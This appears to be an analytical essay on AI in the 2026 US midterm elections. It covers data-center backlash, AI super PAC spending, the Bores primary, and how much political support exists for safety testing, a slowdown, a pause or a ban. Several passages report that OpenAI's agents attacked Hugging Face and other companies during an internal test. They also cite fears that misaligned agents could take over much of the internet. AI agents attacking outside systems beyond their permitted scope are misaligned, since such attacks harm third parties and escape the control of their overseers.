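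TrueDot's respondents named higher electricity bills most often (23 percent), followed by AI harms and strain on the power grid (15 percent each) and water use (13 percent). "AI harms" covers everything from lost jobs to extinction, so the share thinking mainly of extinction must have been below 15 percent, perhaps well below. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), University of Massachusetts researchers likewise report that 28 percent of respondents explained their opposition by citing the environment and 15 percent quality of life.

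However, people may mention water because it is an easy way to explain a broader dislike of AI. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) supports this view. In August, the research firm Public First asked 2,007 adults whether America should build more data centers for different purposes. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42 percent were in favor and 24 percent against. For training AI models, 31 percent were in favor and 33 percent against. Net support was therefore 20 points lower for AI training, although both kinds of data center need power and cooling.

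Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, concluded that the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general, but his poll can't show what kind of concern. People may prefer a data center that serves their bank because they find banking useful, without fearing AI. They may also have guessed that AI data centers use more electricity.

Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center suggest that pessimism about AI does not explain much of the opposition to local data centers. That opposition rose sharply between the spring and summer of 2026, while views of AI's impact stayed level. Heavy users of AI were also less pessimistic about it than nonusers, but the two groups opposed a nearby data center at similar rates (60 and 64 percent).

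The two sets of findings are compatible if dislike of AI makes people less willing to put up with local harms. A town may accept noise from a hospital that it would not accept from a data center running a chatbot. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's chief executive, described focus groups in which people were told that data centers support GPS and Netflix. According to Mills, they answered that those services already worked and asked why more data centers were needed. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* also found that close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents considered all five factors it asked about, from local resources to AI development.

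Researchers could separate the motives better by surveying a random sample of people who live near a planned data center. They would tell half that it will train AI models and the other half that it will store bank records, and give both groups the same figures for water and power use. No one has done this yet, but distrust of AI seems to add to the opposition, while concerns about bills, water and land use would probably produce much of it anyway.

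### Did the parties differ?

AI met the last of the conditions in *The American Voter* least clearly. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, voters trusted Democrats and Republicans almost equally on AI (38 to 37 percent) and equally on data centers (38 percent each). A pollster quoted by Pluribus News said that data centers "don't have a partisan friend." Voters had heard senators from both parties express alarm about extinction, although Trump dismissed it.

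Democrats may have gained an advantage on data centers by the election. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point lead on the issue in a Hart Research survey of voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in that result, published the survey. People who have just voted for a party also tend to say it would handle most things better, so the lead could be partly a result of their vote rather than a cause.

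Candidates in both parties moved in the same direction, which made the difference harder to see. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, for example, had both turned against new data centers. In November Abbott, the Republican, lost, and Shapiro, the Democrat, won another term. Voters may have trusted one governor's change of position more than the other's, but party is a simpler explanation for the results.

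President Trump's unpopularity probably mattered much more to the national result than fear of AI did. Most voters were exhausted and exasperated by him, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), and a September Reuters/Ipsos poll put his approval at 32 percent. Voters who felt this way had a reason to vote Democratic whether or not they had an opinion about AI. *Reason* argues that his unpopularity and AI are connected, because he was almost alone among national politicians in praising data centers. He may have lost some support for that, but the exit polls can't separate this loss from anger over prices and the war.

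### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry entered the election through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, supports light regulation. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By late June it had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

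Its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped unseat Ohio Democratic Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. Public First, a network that favors AI regulation and whose backers include Anthropic, was on the other side.

By late June, AI super PACs had put more than $50 million into 35 elections, Fortune (2026) reported. Groups favoring safety rules contributed nearly $28 million of that, more than the $22 million from groups like Leading the Future. The magazine concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return. After the general election, Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the well-funded groups opposing strict rules had struggled to turn money into victories.

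Counting victories is a poor way to judge this spending, because a super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future endorsed Representatives Val Hoyle of Oregon and Rob Menendez of New Jersey, who both won their primaries (Gizmodo, 2026), but sitting members of Congress rarely lose primaries.

A super PAC can also lose races and still get what it wants. If other legislators see it spend millions against a colleague who regulated AI, they may avoid the subject. In Overton's terms, the group would have raised the penalty for taking a position. Legislators would then introduce fewer bills to regulate AI, an effect that election results would not show.

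### Alex Bores in New York

The clearest test of AI safety as a campaign issue came on June 23, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had helped write the RAISE Act, a New York law that sets safety requirements for companies building the most advanced AI. Newsday (2026) reports that Leading the Future targeted Bores because of his AI legislation. The group spent about $8 million against him.

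Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39.1 percent, according to the news digest AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Groups supporting Bores spent $19.26 million, more than twice the amount spent against him, according to the same summary. If that figure and Fortune's are both right, about two-thirds of all the money from groups favoring safety rules went into this race.

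A primary is in some ways a good place to look for issue voting, because voters cannot choose by party. Bores also had a record on AI, built over years, that set him apart, and the spending on both sides made it hard for voters to miss.

Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety. Lasher was retiring congressman Jerry Nadler's chosen successor, according to the headline of NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was also running. Voters may have liked Bores's position on AI and preferred Lasher for other reasons. To show that the issue hurt Bores, researchers would need to find people who didn't vote for him but would have if he had never worked on AI.

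A victory for Bores would have been almost as hard to interpret as his defeat, because his supporters might have been voting against billionaires as much as for safety rules. If just over 2 percent of voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, he would have won, and reporters would probably have said that AI safety wins elections. In his concession speech, Bores said he had not run to make a point about AI, but that powerful people "wanted to make me an example in this race."

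A candidate identified with AI safety finished within about four points of the winner in a high-profile contest, so the subject did not stop him from being competitive, but $19 million of support was not enough for him to win. The electorate was very different from the country as a whole, and it voted a month before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on outside companies.

Adam Kovacevich, who leads Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said afterward that it was too early to call any of the spending strategies a complete success or failure. Bores had claimed that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races not to talk about AI. If so, the general election could have few races like his that test whether AI moves votes.

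### Ohio and Texas

In the fall, the most prominent AI-related contests were about data centers instead. In Ohio, Brown returned to the Senate by defeating the Republican Jon Husted by about five points. Lundry writes that Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and that a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around his neck. The exit poll in CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown, and that he also led by a wide margin among independents and people who rated the economy badly.

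To change a narrow loss into a five-point win, Brown needed about 2.5 percent of all voters to switch from Husted, or a somewhat larger number of extra supporters to turn out. The data center issue could have made that difference in a state with 21 local measures on the ballot. But Brown was a well-known former senator running in a very good year for Democrats, who also won the Ohio governorship.

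In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. These three wins are striking, but they are also the races journalists would pick out afterward, and a fair count would include Democrats who campaigned on data centers and lost.

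The magazine Reason cites an analysis of advertising data in which Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the advertisements no longer distinguished the candidates. Campaigns in difficult districts may also have been quicker to raise the subject, in which case the advertisements would look harmful even if they helped a little.

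In an October poll, 47 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed data centers, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). Many of them were presumably going to vote for a Democrat anyway, and TrueDot's experiment suggests that such questions exaggerate an issue's influence.

Randomized tests of campaign videos avoid that problem by comparing how people say they will vote after watching different messages. Blue Rose combined tests of more than 1,000 videos made between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Blue Rose measured the effect within the survey, so it may have faded before anyone voted. The example it published is about jobs rather than extinction. It warns that AI will eliminate most jobs, and promises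 workers a new job, health care and protection from losing their homes, paid for by the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI.

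## Which AI policies can a politician now safely support?

Candidates who campaigned against data centers in November 2026 took little risk, because most voters in both parties already opposed having one nearby. By December, an American politician in either party could also support independent safety testing of the most powerful AI systems without much risk, and many Democrats could call for slower development. A general pause and a ban on superintelligence had far fewer sponsors.

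Treviño's six steps run from unthinkable to policy, but he set no thresholds between them. Judging each proposal by who supports it makes the placement less arbitrary:

- Unthinkable: no sitting legislator supports it in public.
- Radical: a few legislators do, mostly in safe seats.
- Acceptable: influential people in industry or politics propose it, but few elected leaders have adopted it.
- Sensible: mainstream senators or governors in at least one party support it.
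- Popular: leading politicians in both parties support some version, as do large majorities of voters.
- Policy: it is binding law.

| Policy | Step in the US | Backers | Opponents | Closest poll result | Law anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety testing | Popular | Van Hollen, Newsom, Amodei; Trump if voluntary | Trump if mandatory | 86% support independent standards | Partly, in California and the EU |
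| Government power to block risky training | Acceptable | Amodei, Sanders, Casar | Sacks | No direct question | Only for releases, in the EU |
| Deliberate slowdown | Sensible | Van Hollen, Amodei, Altman, Musk | Trump, Huang | 47% say slow down | No |
| General pause | Radical | Sanders, Casar | Trump, Amodei | 30% say stop until safety can be evaluated | No |
| International ban on superintelligence | Radical | Sanders; more than 70 British parliamentarians | Trump, the British government | No direct question | No |

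### Independent safety testing

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of Americans thought AI companies should have to satisfy independent safety standards, even at the cost of slower progress. Only 9 percent disagreed. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports two surveys from January and February that year, one in ten closely contested House districts and one in eight states, most with competitive Senate races. In each, 81 percent of likely voters preferred regulatory guardrails, while 6 to 8 percent preferred no regulation. The institute campaigns for such rules, but Quinnipiac, which does not, found similar support.

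Politicians disagree mainly about whether testing should be compulsory. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new official name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

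The accord creates no legal duties, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility," while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start." The accord makes testing safer for Republicans to support because they can endorse outside audits without contradicting the president.

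Democrats have gone further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime." California Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the United States has no equivalent federal law.

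### Power to block training

A failed test matters only if somebody can act on the result. In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a fuller legal framework, in which government testers or licensed outsiders could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). That addition is important because a regulator who can act only at release would be too late to prevent accidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

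Few elected politicians have proposed a power this broad. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest, since it would require federal approval before companies could deploy advanced systems. The EU can restrict or recall a model that poses serious risks, but this power covers models on the market, not training runs. The Trump administration had already exercised a similar power without a law designed for the purpose, by using export controls to hold back some models.

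The 86 percent who want independent standards presumably expect somebody to stop companies that fail to meet them, but Quinnipiac didn't specify who in its question. Some of them might not trust this administration with that power, given that 67 percent of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

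Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes rules to its own advantage (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Some writers on the left share his suspicion. Noah wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026). Karpf accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

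A limit on speed can protect whoever is ahead, but other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so smaller rivals could catch up without the same burden. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stronger laws and that complying with the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted protection from regulation would more likely ask for one weak federal law that overrides state laws.

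### A deliberate slowdown

The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The day began with Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Trump resisted the call because he thought China would gain an advantage.

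Most Americans agree that development should slow. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated." In the same month, CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. A Republican who calls for a slowdown therefore agrees with a narrow majority of the party's voters but disagrees with its president.

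Politicians also benefit from the vagueness of the word "slow." Van Hollen said the country should "pump the brakes until we have rules in place," which could mean either a modest slowdown or a pause.

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

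Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He supposes, optimistically, that once AI begins to improve itself, it will go through six more generations before reaching a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because companies could keep using their older models for the same research.

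### A pause or a ban

The Sanders–Casar bill includes both of the policies that remain radical in the United States. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until the new federal department had written safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti gave it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

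Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so the bill has support beyond one senator, but it has no prominent sponsor from a closely divided state. Even Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling later models from the weak ones available then.

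Public support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. In April 2023, 69 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause when a pollster asked about that policy alone. In September 2026, when people could also choose to slow down, only 30 percent chose to stop and 47 percent preferred a slowdown. These results don't show that support has fallen, because many of those who preferred a slowdown might also have supported a short pause.

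Quinnipiac's 30 percent is a poor guide to support for banning superintelligence. Those respondents chose to stop development only until companies could show their systems were safe, whereas the bill's ban is permanent. But the ban wouldn't apply to ordinary AI products, so it could also appeal to people who don't want all development of powerful AI to stop.

An international ban would need China's agreement. Sanders compares it to the nuclear arms treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In Britain the idea is closer to acceptable, since its supporters in Parliament include former ministers, though the government declined to back it.

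### What other governments have signed

Leaders outside the United States have mostly proposed oversight rather than a halt. On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

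Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers. The two countries' absence from even a mild declaration suggests that an enforceable ban is far from becoming policy.

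### Does support survive costs and China?

Opponents of regulation argue that people support safety rules only until they hear the drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question did mention one drawback, slower AI development, and 86 percent still said yes. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they may see a delay as a benefit.

Combining the two polls gives a fairer test. Even if all of the 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast support independent standards, another 22 percent of the population must support them. So at least about 61 percent of the remaining 36 percent would accept slower development in return for independent standards. This assumes that both polls describe the same public, which is reasonable because they appeared about a week apart.

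Voters might react more strongly to costs that affect them directly. Axios reported that about 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to hopes for AI by July 2026. A sharp slowdown in AI development could therefore reduce many people's retirement savings. Fewer people would probably support slower development if a poll question mentioned those losses.

Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 American adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. If the exact shares are 80 and 48 percent, then between 28 and 48 percent rate both goals that highly. Opponents of a slowdown have the best chance of persuading this group, since its members also don't want to lose to China.

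The risk of losing ground to China is real. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. If an American company trained two major models a year, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days for each would total 120 to 180 days. Chinese companies could use that time to catch up, although the American company would lose less than the full total because most of its work would continue. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through tighter controls on chip exports.

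The AI Policy Institute also found that voters wanted to keep enemies from getting AI, by 4 to 1 in the Senate states. Sacks could cite that result to support racing ahead, and Amodei could cite it to support export controls. A randomized experiment would be more useful than any of these polls. Pollsters could ask one group about mandatory testing alone, tell a second that it might lead to lost jobs or savings, and tell a third that China would not adopt the same rule.

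### Do politicians follow the public?

Overton thought that politicians follow changes in public opinion. On AI regulation, opinion did come first. Most Americans supported a pause in 2023, and 81 percent of voters in contested areas wanted guardrails by early 2026. But most of the proposals by national figures came within a few weeks in September 2026, and support that had been high for years can't by itself explain why they came so suddenly.

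Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, when the public already favored regulation, then hurried to put an oversight law into effect two years later. The two laws differ, so he might have preferred the second on its merits, but the politics had clearly changed as well.

Company leaders are one possible cause. A senator who called for a slowdown after September 12 could cite the heads of the four biggest companies. But Sanders, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress had called for action before that day, so Amodei's essay can't have prompted them. Congress had also passed no licensing law after the executives' warnings in 2023.

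Executives are also poor messengers. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October lawmakers and White House officials saw those leaders as a political liability. The executives' statements probably helped politicians more by making it harder for opponents to say that regulation would destroy the industry than by persuading voters.

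The attack on Hugging Face fits the timing better, because it became public in July, before the Sanders–Casar plan, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Amodei also gives it as one of his two reasons for slowing down. An incident may make people who already support safety rules care about them much more, and a poll on regulation would not show that change. If politicians respond to how much voters care about an issue rather than how many support a policy, Overton could still be right.

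Competition between politicians helps explain why so many acted at once. Newsom and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, both possible presidential candidates, announced their measures within five days of each other. Cappelletti writes that potential candidates for 2028 had "rushed" to show they took the issue seriously. They had good reason to compete, because in Labow's survey 39 percent of adults trusted neither party on AI, while 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent trusted Republicans more. But rivalry among Americans can't explain why Burnham and Guterres also called for action that fall, so the incidents and warnings they had all seen probably mattered more.

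Trump is the clearest exception to Overton's rule. He opposed a slowdown although most Americans, including most Republicans, thought AI was moving too fast. He can't run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than members of Congress do. He can also veto any AI bill the new Democratic Congress passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A vote on mandatory testing would show whether Republicans seeking re-election side with voters or with the president.
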